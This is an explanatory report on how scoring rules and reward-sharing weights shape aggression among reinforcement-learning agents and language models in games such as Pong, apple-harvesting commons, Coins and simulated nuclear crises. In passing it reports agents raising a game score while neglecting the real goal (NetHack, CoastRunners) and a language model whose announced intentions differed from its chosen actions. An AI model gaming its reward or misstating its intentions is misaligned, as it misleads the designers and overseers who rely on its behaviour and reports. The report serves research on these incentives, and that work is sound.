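# How scoring rules in multi-agent games shape the aggression AI agents learn

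## Games, rewards and what counts as aggression

When AI agents play games against one another, how often they attack, threaten, bargain or cooperate varies widely from game to game. Part of this variation comes from the scoring rule, which turns a game's outcome into a number for each player. Researchers have studied its effect in the video game Pong, on small grid maps where simulated players compete for food, in the board game Diplomacy and in simulated crises between nuclear powers. Some of the players are reinforcement learning agents, which start with no skill and learn from numbers they receive during play. Others are language models such as GPT or Claude, which are already trained. The experimenter describes the situation and the stakes to them in words.

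### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of a game, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. Early in training, the agent picks most actions at random. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents to play Pong. Every action was random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 5% over the first million steps.

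Their method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation. Suppose the estimate for "move up" is 2.0. The agent moves up, collects a reward of 1 and lands in a situation whose best action has an estimate of 3.0. If a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as an immediate one, this experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, and the agent shifts its estimate part of the way from 2.0 towards 3.7. Over millions of repetitions, an action can acquire a high estimate even when it earns nothing itself and the reward comes many steps later, so the agent can learn to attack or share without being told to.

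The 0.9 in this example is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies reward for each step of delay. An agent with discount factor γ maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. For example, plan A might yield 5 now and 2 at the next step, while plan B yields nothing until two steps from now, when it yields 10. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 and B is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so the agent chooses B. At γ = 0.5, A is worth 6 and B is worth 2.5, so the agent chooses A. If plan B consists of driving a rival away from a resource, only the agent with γ = 0.9 attacks. An agent's horizon is how far ahead consequences count for it, which the length of the game or a deadline can also limit.

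A game with several such agents is a Markov game. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, list its parts: the players, the possible states, the actions open to each player, the probability that a given combination of actions leads from one state to another, and a separate reward function for every player. Each player often sees only part of the state. Since the next state depends on what everyone does, the value of an action depends on the other players' policies, which change as those players learn. A move that worked against clumsy opponents may stop working. In self-play, a common way to supply opponents, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponents therefore improve along with it, and all of them have learned from the same reward.

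### Rules, score, reward and stated objective

"The aim of the game" can mean several things, which this report keeps separate. The rules of play determine which moves are legal and what they do. The scoring rule assigns each player a number for the outcome. Many games also have a win condition, an event that ends the game in one side's favour, such as reaching 21 points in Pong or controlling 18 supply centres in Diplomacy. The reward is the number that a learning agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. A stated objective is a goal written in a language model's instructions.

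Pong shows how one board can carry different games. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player who misses loses the point. Tampuu and colleagues left all of this alone and changed only the rewards that followed a miss:

| Rewards (left player, right player) | Right player misses | Left player misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Cooperative | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Under the classic rewards, the agents learned to serve quickly. Under the cooperative rewards, they put off serving, because play could only bring a penalty, and once the ball was moving they tried to keep it in play. Pong still counted points towards 21, but neither agent gained anything by scoring.

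A game's score and an agent's reward can also differ from what the designer wants. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that play the dungeon game NetHack, where final victory is too distant to guide a beginner. Researchers commonly train such agents on the game score instead, which rises with killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon, and the agents raised the score while neglecting victory. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that in the boat race CoastRunners, even the official score rewards players for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress round the course. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the general problem. A designer must give a separate agent a signal to maximise that reflects the designer's preferences, and the designer may observe more than the agent can. An experimenter who reports only the scoring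 rule has therefore not fully described the agent's incentives.

Changing the scoring rules does not always change how agents play. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) presents games by AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play, under a variant that scores stalemate as a win. At first glance, these games look almost the same as classical ones. How much a scoring change matters presumably depends on how close play comes to the outcomes it affects.

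Language models complicate matters because they receive no training reward during the crisis simulations. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models act for eight fictional nations, each with a brief history and goals. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models lead two nuclear powers through scenarios whose text spelled out the stakes. Both studies gave every action a severity score and withheld the scores from the models. Rivera and colleagues used theirs only to measure behaviour. Payne also used his to work out who gained territory, which affects how one should read the results.

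### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and social dilemmas

A game is zero-sum when the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. The total need not be zero, because giving every player a ten-point bonus would not change their incentives. Classic Pong is zero-sum. In a general-sum game the total can grow or shrink, as in cooperative Pong, where the pair loses two points for every miss. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player helps itself exactly when it hurts its opponent. In a general-sum game it can do one without the other, so whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on what the attacker gives up, what it gains and how the other player responds.

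An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Such a set is stable, but it may be bad for everyone. Zhang and colleagues add that equilibria are generally intractable to compute in complex games, so we cannot assume that trained agents have reached one.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a stable but bad outcome. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

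| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the conventional notation, the reward for mutual cooperation is R = 3, the temptation to defect against a cooperator is T = 4, the cooperator's "sucker" payoff in that case is S = 0, and the punishment for mutual defection is P = 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

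A social dilemma is a game in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player is tempted or afraid not to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
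- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The payoffs above satisfy all of these conditions. Greed is the payoff difference T − R, and fear is P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* warns against reading them as emotions. Both equal 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, but two related games have only one or the other. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0) has greed without fear. A player gains by exploiting a cooperator but does better to give way to a defector. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, S = 0, P = 1) has fear without greed, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate has no reason to defect. The same distinction applies to attacks in larger games. A bigger prize for knocking out a rival increases greed, while a rule that makes it ruinous to be hit first increases fear.

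In a game that lasts a thousand steps, no single action amounts to cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to whole policies. They sort learned policies into cooperative and defecting ones, let them play each other in every combination, use the average results as R, S, T and P, and check whether these satisfy the inequalities.

### Aggression as behaviour

For game-playing agents, aggression is behaviour that lowers another player's prospects by attack, removal, seizure or threat. Researchers can count such acts without knowing why the player committed them. Psychologists usually require intent as well. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a teaching text, defines aggression as most researchers do, as behaviour intended to harm someone who does not want to be harmed. Intent is hard to apply to a neural network that has learned a table of estimates, and a language model's account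 of its reasons may not match what produced its choice. Intent to harm is also hard or impossible to prove in small children, so *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a longitudinal study, counts forceful hitting, biting, pushing and pulling without requiring evidence of it, though it excludes accidental bumps.

Without intent, the definition has to rely on its list of means, because harm alone covers too much. A text from the US National Academies notes that the potential for harm is the only attribute of aggression everyone agrees on, yet students of animal behaviour generally don't count predation as aggression.

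Aggression is distinct from competitiveness, defection, deception and escalation. Competitiveness is the pursuit of a better result than others get. A Pong player who hits difficult shots is competitive, but the game offers no way to attack the other paddle, so experiments with Pong are only indirect evidence about aggression. Defection is defined by a choice's place in a payoff table and can be entirely peaceful. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a commons in which apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby; a player who strips a patch bare defects without touching anyone. Deception, in these simulations, appears as a gap between what a player announces and what it does. Payne had each model declare an intention and choose an action separately, and GPT-5.2's actions were on average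 slightly milder than its announcements, so a misleading signal can accompany restraint. Escalation is a move to a more severe level of hostile action than the one before. A state that shells its neighbour at the same intensity every turn is aggressive but is not escalating. Moving from a formal protest to recalling an ambassador is escalation, even though it involves no attack.

Pre-emptive strikes are among the cases that are hard to classify. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side striking first would probably survive and that the side hesitating faced annihilation. A strike under those instructions still counts as aggression, because it damages the other player whatever the reason. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) similarly treats the first use of armed force in breach of the UN Charter as prima facie evidence of aggression, but leaves the Security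 Council free to conclude otherwise in light of the circumstances. Excusing pre-emptive strikes would also hide the effect under study, because one way a game's rules may produce attacks is by making players afraid of being hit first.

Defensive threats are harder to classify. In *Definition of Aggression*, an introductory note to the UN definition, Wilmshurst observes that the definition omits threats, although the UN's International Law Commission had decided in 1951 to list threats of aggression as offences in a draft code. For games, the condition attached to the threat is a workable guide. A threat counts as aggression if it leaves the target worse off whether it yields or resists, as "Withdraw or we strike" does. "If you invade, we strike" does not count, because a player that doesn't invade loses nothing. Many threats, such as a missile deployment, come with no clear condition, so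 researchers have to make a judgement and ought to report it.

A shop that cuts its prices until a rival goes bankrupt has ruined the rival's prospects, but it did so by making customers a better offer, which is ordinary competition. That is no longer true if the shop sells below cost and can recover its losses only once the rival has gone, because the price cuts are then worthwhile only if they remove the rival. The same holds in Gathering, an apple-collecting game by Leibo and colleagues, where shooting the other player earns no points and helps the shooter only by keeping that player away. This test is based on payoffs, so it requires no guess about motives, although with real firms the relevant costs may be just as hard to establish.

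### Measuring aggression

The simplest measure is an attack rate. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues counted how often players fired their beam and divided by the time both players were on the map. The rate includes shots that miss and doesn't measure what the hits led to. It can also understate the influence of a player so dangerous that others stay away.

Perolat and colleagues instead measured aggression from the victims' side, with a "peace" metric that gives the average number of players not sitting out a penalty at any given step. If 12 players play for 1,000 steps and 40 hits each remove a player for 25 steps, the group loses 40 × 25 = 1,000 player-steps, or one player per step on average, so peace is 12 − 1 = 11. Late in training, peace fell steadily while the total harvest recovered, because the removals left fewer players picking apples and the stock could regrow. The researchers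 argue that no single number can adequately track such a system, and they report efficiency, equality and sustainability alongside peace.

Territory seized is easy to read off a map, but it leaves out failed attacks and does not distinguish land taken by force from land that a frightened neighbour gave up. In Payne's simulation, the side that takes the more severe action each turn generally gains territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a lead of 5 points ends the game. This rule is part of the incentive the models faced, and it builds in a correlation between severity and territorial gain, so observing that correlation in the simulation is not a new finding.

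An escalation ladder ranks actions by severity, and a player's rung or average rung measures its aggression. Payne's ladder has 30 options, from complete surrender at −95 to strategic nuclear war at 1,000. It ranks a nuclear threat against major cities (850) above a limited nuclear strike on a military target (450), so a model that only threatens to use nuclear weapons can have a higher average than one that has used them.

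The spacing of the rungs is also debatable. Rivera and colleagues give de-escalation −2 points, status-quo actions 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60, following the formula 2ˣ − 4 for x from 1 to 6. They then add up the points for each nation's actions. On this scale a nuclear attack counts as much as five acts of non-violent escalation, and thirty de-escalatory actions cancel it. (They also tried two other sets of weights.) The totals can mislead. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat, a model from Meta, averaged 4.44. Yet GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear action in any of its ten runs, while about 2.6% of Llama-2-Chat's actions were violent and 0.2% were nuclear. GPT-4 scored higher because it committed far more acts of non-violent escalation, 36.5 on average against 7.

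## How much a score counts other players' results

A selfish agent has no reason to pay for an attack that brings it nothing. The same attack can be worth the price if the agent's score also depends on how the victim fares. When the margin of victory decides a match, a point the opponent loses is as good as a point won, whereas a bonus on a team's total sales makes each member poorer when a colleague does badly. One number, the weight w, places such rules on a single scale:

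utility = own reward + w × average reward of the other players

An agent's utility, the quantity it maximises, is its own reward plus w times the average of the other players' rewards. At w = −1 the agent maximises its margin over the average rival, at w = 0 it maximises only its own reward, and at w = +1 it weights the others' average as much as its own reward. With two players, w = +1 means maximising the sum of both rewards. With more players, the average divides the others' rewards by their number, so an agent in a group of n maximises the group's total only if w = n − 1, which is 6 for seven players.

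At w = −1, every game becomes zero-sum, whatever its original rewards. Each player's reward counts once in that player's own utility and −1/(n − 1) times in the utility of each of the n − 1 other players, so the utilities sum to zero.

### When an attack pays

Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's score by c and the victim's by d, including later consequences such as retaliation. With two players, the attacker's utility changes by −c − wd, where w is the weight it gives the victim's score, so attacking raises its utility when w is below −c/d. If c = 1 and d = 3, the threshold is −1/3. A selfish agent (w = 0) doesn't attack, while an agent with w = −1 gains 3 − 1 = 2 by attacking.

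With n players, harm to one of them lowers the others' average by only d/(n − 1), so w has to be below −c(n − 1)/d for an attack to benefit the attacker. At w = −1, the same attack raises the attacker's score by 0.5 among three players, leaves it unchanged among four and lowers it by 0.5 among seven. The five bystanders in the seven-player game each gain about 0.67, because they lose nothing themselves and their rivals' average falls by 4/6, so each player would prefer that someone else attack. Relative scoring therefore does less to encourage attacks that reduce the attacker's own payoff as the number of players grows, provided the score compares a player with the average. If only the margin over the leader counts, harming the leader is worth the full d however many others are playing.

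Many attacks benefit a selfish agent, for example by capturing territory. If the attacker gains g and the victim loses d in a game with n players, a positive weight w deters the attack only if it exceeds g(n − 1)/d. With g = 1 and d = 3, that threshold is 1/3 for two players but 2 for seven. In the seven-player game, an agent with w = +1 would still attack one of the six others, because it counts only a sixth of the victim's loss and so gains 1 − 3/6 = +0.5.

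The same arithmetic governs the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1. A player with weight w faces these utilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 + w |

Defecting raises the player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, whatever the other does, so cooperating is the better choice once w exceeds 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the player is indifferent. At w = −1 the game is zero-sum. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 0, and exploiting a cooperator scores 4. The advantage of defecting rises from 1 at w = 0 to 4 at w = −1, but this doesn't change the player's choice, because selfish players already defect.

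A negative weight does more damage where selfish players could have cooperated. For the Stag Hunt and Chicken games with the payoffs given earlier, the thresholds are:

| Game | Defection is best whatever the other does | Cooperation is best whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | w < 1/3 | w > 1/3 |
| Stag Hunt | w < −1/4 | w > 1/2 |
| Chicken | w < −1/4 | w > 1/2 |

In Chicken, a selfish player facing a defector gives way, which leaves it with 1 point and the defector with 4. If it refuses, they collide and both get 0. Refusing is therefore an attack with c = 1 and d = 4, and the player prefers it when w is below −1/4. In Stag Hunt, an agent with such a weight defects against a partner it could have trusted and ends up with fewer points itself.

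### Pong along the scale

The Pong experiment by Tampuu and colleagues covers weights from w = −1 to w = +1. They kept the penalty for losing the ball at −1 and trained agents under nine different rewards for scoring, from +1 down to −1. If a player's own result is −1 for losing the ball and 0 for scoring, then scoring is worth w times the opponent's −1, or −w. A reward of +0.5 for scoring therefore corresponds to w = −0.5.

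Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that applies Q-learning to the raw screen image. The two networks learned independently and treated each other as part of the environment. After 50 rounds of training with 250,000 steps each, every pair played ten games, with these average results:

| Reward for scoring | w | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
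|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | −0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | +0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | +0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | +1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

At the cooperative end of the scoring range, the paddles sometimes moved to the upper edge of the screen and passed the ball back and forth in a straight line. The edge helped because a random action there could push a paddle in only one direction. Angled shots off the walls, which are harder to return, had almost disappeared.

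In Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, members of the team describe the transition from competition to collaboration as smooth, which fits serving time for positive rewards but not the other columns. Wall bounces are most frequent at w = −0.25, well away from the competitive end. Rallies first get shorter and then jump from 6 hits to more than 400 between w = 0.5 and w = 0.75. The standard deviations at the last two settings are 535 and 543 hits, because some rallies went on indefinitely and others ended early. These figures measure variation between games and don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Rally length is also an ambiguous measure of cooperation, since two good competitors return many balls too.

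Serving time is the easiest measure to interpret. Random actions alone restart the game after slightly more than 400 frames, so agents that earned nothing or less for scoring had effectively stopped serving. In theory, agents should also refuse to serve when the reward for scoring is 0.5. Between equal players who each win half the points, the expected reward from a rally is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 when the reward for scoring is 1, but (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 when it is 0.5. The agents trained at 0.5 still served, after 148 frames. Tampuu and colleagues found that their competitive agents overestimated future rewards, often expecting about 0.5 when near zero was realistic, and they suspect that better estimates would produce cooperation at higher rewards for scoring. The weight at which behaviour changes therefore depends on the learning method as well as the scoring rule.

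### Negative weights: spite and status

Tampuu and colleagues set the weights themselves, but in evolutionary theory a negative weight can arise without anyone choosing it. Behaviour is spiteful in W. D. Hamilton's sense if an individual harms itself in order to harm another more (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003, *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*). Standard models of evolution in very large populations rule out spite, because a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average, and hurting a single opponent barely changes that average.

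Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the theory to small populations, where the average does move. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, sets out the consequence. Suppose a population of N players splits into games of n players each. A newcomer with a different strategy can establish itself if it earns more than the average of everyone else, including the players in other games, whom it cannot affect. Evolution then favours the behaviour of an agent with weight

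w = −(n − 1)/(N − 1).

If everyone plays in the same game, N = n and w = −1. For games between pairs, w is −1/9 in a population of 10 and about −0.001 in a population of 1,000. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), which models bargaining, likewise finds that spite becomes rarer in larger populations when selection is strong. The same argument should apply to developers who train several agents and keep the one that beats the rest. If the pool is small and the candidates play against one another, the developers are selecting for some willingness to harm opponents, even if the reward doesn't count the opponents' results.

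*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) applies this to armed conflict. In its model, two rivals receive a proposal for splitting a prize of 1. If they fight instead, each spends resources, and its chance of winning depends on its strength and its share of the total spending. Two equally strong, selfish rivals would each spend 1/4 and win half the time, so a fight is worth 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 to each, and they accept any offer of at least 1/4. Under evolutionary pressure in a population of n, the smallest acceptable share is (1/4) × n/(n − 1), which is 1/3 for four players and 1/2 for two.

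In the extreme case of two players, each spends half the prize's value, so together they use up the entire prize and can each expect to end up with nothing. A player offered 0.4 of the prize still fights, because accepting would leave it 0.2 behind its rival. The model leaves out uncertainty about strength and every other standard explanation of war. Its account of how such a rule would spread among governments, by imitation or by the replacement of unsuccessful leaders, is only a sketch.

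People in laboratory experiments have rejected peaceful splits even though fighting left them with less. In one experiment that the paper cites, equally strong players turned down a 30:70 division, although a fight left each with only about 12% of the prize on average. In another, stronger players often refused an equal split. Relative scoring would explain both results, but a dislike of unfair offers would too.

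Social psychologists designed the "maximizing difference" game to separate rivalry from greed. In a typical version, both players get 6 if both choose A, and both get 0 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who picks B gets 5 and the other gets 0. Choosing B never raises a player's payoff, and against A it lowers that payoff from 6 to 5 but puts the player 5 points ahead. Against A, a player with w below −1/6 prefers B. Many participants chose B in these experiments, which shows that people can act on a negative weight even when the rules pay them only for their own points. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spite, meaning behaviour that harms both sides, as rare in other animals and surprisingly common in humans.

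The economist Martin Shubik analysed a more extreme preference in his work on games of status, where players care only about their rank. Harming a rival then benefits a player only if it changes the ranking. A player with 10 points gains nothing from an attack that lowers its own score by 1 and reduces a rival's from 20 to 17, although it would gain 2 at w = −1. If the rival had 11.5 points, the same attack would put the player ahead, 9 to 8.5. Players in a game of status should therefore concentrate their attacks on rivals close to them in the ranking, while a score based on the average margin rewards the same amount of harm equally, whichever rival suffers it.

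Spite can also have useful effects. In Ireland's model of firms that choose how much to produce, the gap between price and cost, as a share of the price, is (N − n)/(εn(N − 1)), where N is the number of firms in the population, n is the number in each market, and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. With two firms per market and ε = 2, the gap is 25% if there are very many such markets, but zero if the two firms are the entire population. Each firm then produces more than would maximise its own profit because the lower price also hurts its rival, and customers pay less. In *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, fair and selfish strategies did equally well in a simulated population until the modellers added altruists, which gave the selfish strategy an advantage. Adding spiteful players removed that advantage.

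In such cases, it is hard to tell spite from norm enforcement. *Punishment*, a review of the evolutionary functions of punishment, points out that a preference for punishing could evolve because punishing leaves the punisher better off relative to the target, even if the target's behavior never improves.

### Positive weights: how much sharing is enough?

For agents that share rewards, the thresholds above can be converted into a measure of how hard cooperation is. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let each player keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. A game's self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is still everyone's best choice. Keeping s of one's own reward and receiving 1 − s of the others' average reward gives the same preferences as w = (1 − s)/s. The prisoner's dilemma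 above has a threshold of w = 1/3, so its self-interest level is 3/4, and players can keep just under three quarters of what they earn and still find it best to cooperate. In some larger games the required sharing doesn't grow with the number of players, while in others the players have to give away almost everything.

That calculation needs a payoff table, which games played over thousands of steps don't have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated the level by training agents. The agents first kept all their own rewards, so that they learned to act selfishly, and the researchers then lowered s in stages until the group reached its best result. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share apples that regrow, much as in the commons of Perolat and colleagues. The group collected 208 apples on average at s = 0.46,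 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The estimated level there was between 0.25 and 0.29.

Commons Harvest required a w between 2 and 2.4, and Clean Up required one between 2.4 and 3. Weighting oneself and the average of the others equally (w = +1) would have been too low in both. Full team reward (w = 6) was more than either needed, and it performed slightly worse than the estimated level in follow-up training, perhaps because an agent that receives a seventh of everything has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. These estimates come from five training runs and depend on the agents starting out selfish. Agents that began with no experience of others learned to cooperate at somewhat lower weights, though more slowly.

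In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward sharing made the results slightly worse. Agents can eat red mushrooms that reward only themselves or green ones that reward everybody. Although this looks like a social dilemma, even a selfish agent does best by eating green mushrooms, because each kind grows back where players eat it and eating green ones encourages more of them.

None of this measures attacks. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) included them in two similar five-player games: HarvestPatch, with apples in patches, and Cleanup, with a river. Players could fire a beam that lowered their own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Selfish agents used it so much at the start of training that their total reward was negative. They quickly learned from selfish reward alone to stop attacking, as the threshold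 predicts for w = 0, but they went on to exhaust the apples or neglect the river.

McKee and colleagues gave their agents a social value orientation, a term from psychology for a preference about how to split rewards between oneself and others. They expressed it as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. A target angle of 0° corresponds to the agent getting all the reward, 45° to an equal split, and 90° to the others getting it all. During training, each agent lost reward in proportion to the gap between the actual and target angles.

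This differs from a fixed weight because an agent at 45° incurs no penalty when everyone's rewards are equally low. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses a later version that instead projects the two rewards onto the target direction. The weight then equals the tangent of the angle, so 45° corresponds to w = 1.

The average total rewards and equality scores (1 means that all agents received the same) were:

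| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists earned a lot in total but distributed it very unevenly. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, so most specialised in helping while a few collected the reward. Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality, and in Cleanup they also earned far more. We can therefore tell little about the outcome from a well-intentioned setting, such as 90° or 45°, without also looking at how rewards are distributed within the group.

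### Envy and guilt

Some agents weigh other players' results differently depending on whether they are ahead or behind. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapts a model from behavioural economics in which a player dislikes unequal results. The model subtracts two penalties from the player's reward: α times the average amount by which others are ahead, and β times the average amount by which others are behind. The researchers loosely call these penalties envy and guilt, and they got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

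A player with both aversions who trails everyone else has utility r − α(m − r), where r is its own reward and m is the others' average. This equals (1 + α)r − αm, so the player has the same preferences as an agent with w = −α/(1 + α), or −5/6 for α = 5. A player ahead of everyone else has w = β/(1 − β), or about +0.05. The aversion to being behind thus makes a trailing agent nearly as hostile as one that scores itself by its margin, even though inequity aversion is usually listed among the methods for promoting cooperation.

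The games were again Harvest and Cleanup, with five players and a beam that deducted 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's. By the formula above, firing benefits an agent if w is below −1 × 4/50 = −0.08. A selfish agent does not meet this condition, but an envious agent that is behind easily does. The benefit stops once the target is no longer ahead, so envy doesn't justify unlimited fines. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apples, because it fined the players who took too many, but the group lost huge amounts of reward to the fines. In Cleanup, envy didn't help, because fining players doesn't make cleaning the river more attractive. Guilt worked better there. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, but nearly the whole group had to be guilty agents, or the others would exploit them.

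A small test ruled out the possibility that envious agents were simply protecting a common resource. Two players sat in separate rooms with apples, and one had twice as many as the other. The poorer player could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents did not press it, but envious agents did, although they gained no apples by it. This is a clear example of aggression as defined here. The attack lost them nothing, and it was caused by a reward term that the researchers had added to make agents fairer.

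### Contracts

A weight on other players' results covers everything that happens to them, while a contract can transfer reward between players for particular actions. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a binding contract of this kind before play begins. If all the others accept, the transfers apply automatically. Otherwise, the agents play the original game.

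In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector loses nothing, and its victim loses 3. The players can sign a contract that requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. Under the contract, defecting against a cooperator gives −1.5 instead of 0, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector gives −1.5 instead of −3, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection. Each agent has a selfish reason to sign, because without the contract both would defect and get −2, and with it both cooperate and get −1.

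Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead to the highest possible total score in any game where the players observe the full state, as long as a single agent proposes the contract and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. This holds for every equilibrium in which no player relies on empty threats. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced the best total score in the prisoner's dilemma. With an adapted training method, agents using contracts also matched or beat a single controller running all the agents in nearly every test on harvesting, cleaning and letting an ambulance through traffic.

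The proposer can design the contract to keep the entire gain for itself, leaving the others no better off than without it. If two or more agents can make proposals, the guarantee fails. Agents cannot break a contract in this model, and the researchers designed the possible terms for each game by hand. Their harvesting game had no beam, so the results do not directly show that contracts prevent attacks. However, a fine larger than the profit from an attack would have the same effect on a selfish agent as the fine for defecting.

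Players have a reason to make a contract only if both can gain from it. When two players each score themselves by their margin over the other, no agreement can benefit both, because anything that improves one player's margin worsens the other's. An owner who gives an agent w = −1 in a two-player game therefore also removes its reason to sign a peace treaty.

### What shared reward leaves in place

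Sharing rewards between two players stops attacks in which the victim loses more than the attacker gains. But a shared reward covers only the players whose results enter the formula, and it can make attacks on everyone else more attractive. Suppose an agent that attacks an outsider loses 1 point, while each of its four teammates gains 0.5. A selfish agent would not attack, but one that maximises the team's total would, because the team gains 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 point. Designers of team games want this behaviour, and OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the battle game Dota 2, used a shared team reward to fight another team. Sellers that maximise their joint profit similarly have a reason to stop undercutting one another and to overcharge their customers.

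An agent that maximises the group's total score will also sacrifice a teammate whenever the others gain more than that teammate loses. This can happen in an overcrowded commons. In the apple-picking experiments of Perolat and colleagues described earlier, the harvest recovered while players were knocking one another out of the game. Willis and colleagues found that in their version of Commons Harvest, one skilled agent working alone collected more than all seven together. With an effective team reward, all seven would have been better off if six had waited in an empty corner. Their agents didn't find this solution, but a reward based on the total favours it and doesn't penalise agents for achieving it by force.

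Agents trained to share are also vulnerable to agents that do not. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, showed this in a two-player game called Coins. A player scores 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. By the threshold for profitable attacks, an agent with a weight above 1/2 will leave those coins alone. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards (w = +1) did so and scored 68 points each when they played together, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish agents. But a cooperator paired with a selfish agent scored 58 points less than a second selfish agent would have, and its partner scored 41 points more by exploiting it than by cooperating.

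Their remedy was a conditional cooperator based on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Copying a single move makes little sense in a game of many small steps, so the agent learns two full policies, one trained on shared reward and the other on selfish reward. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner does something a cooperator would not, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without that move and records how much the partner stands to gain from it. Once these gains exceed a limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

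| Strategy in Coins | Points with its own kind | Loss from meeting a selfish agent, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional | 63 | 16 | +33 |

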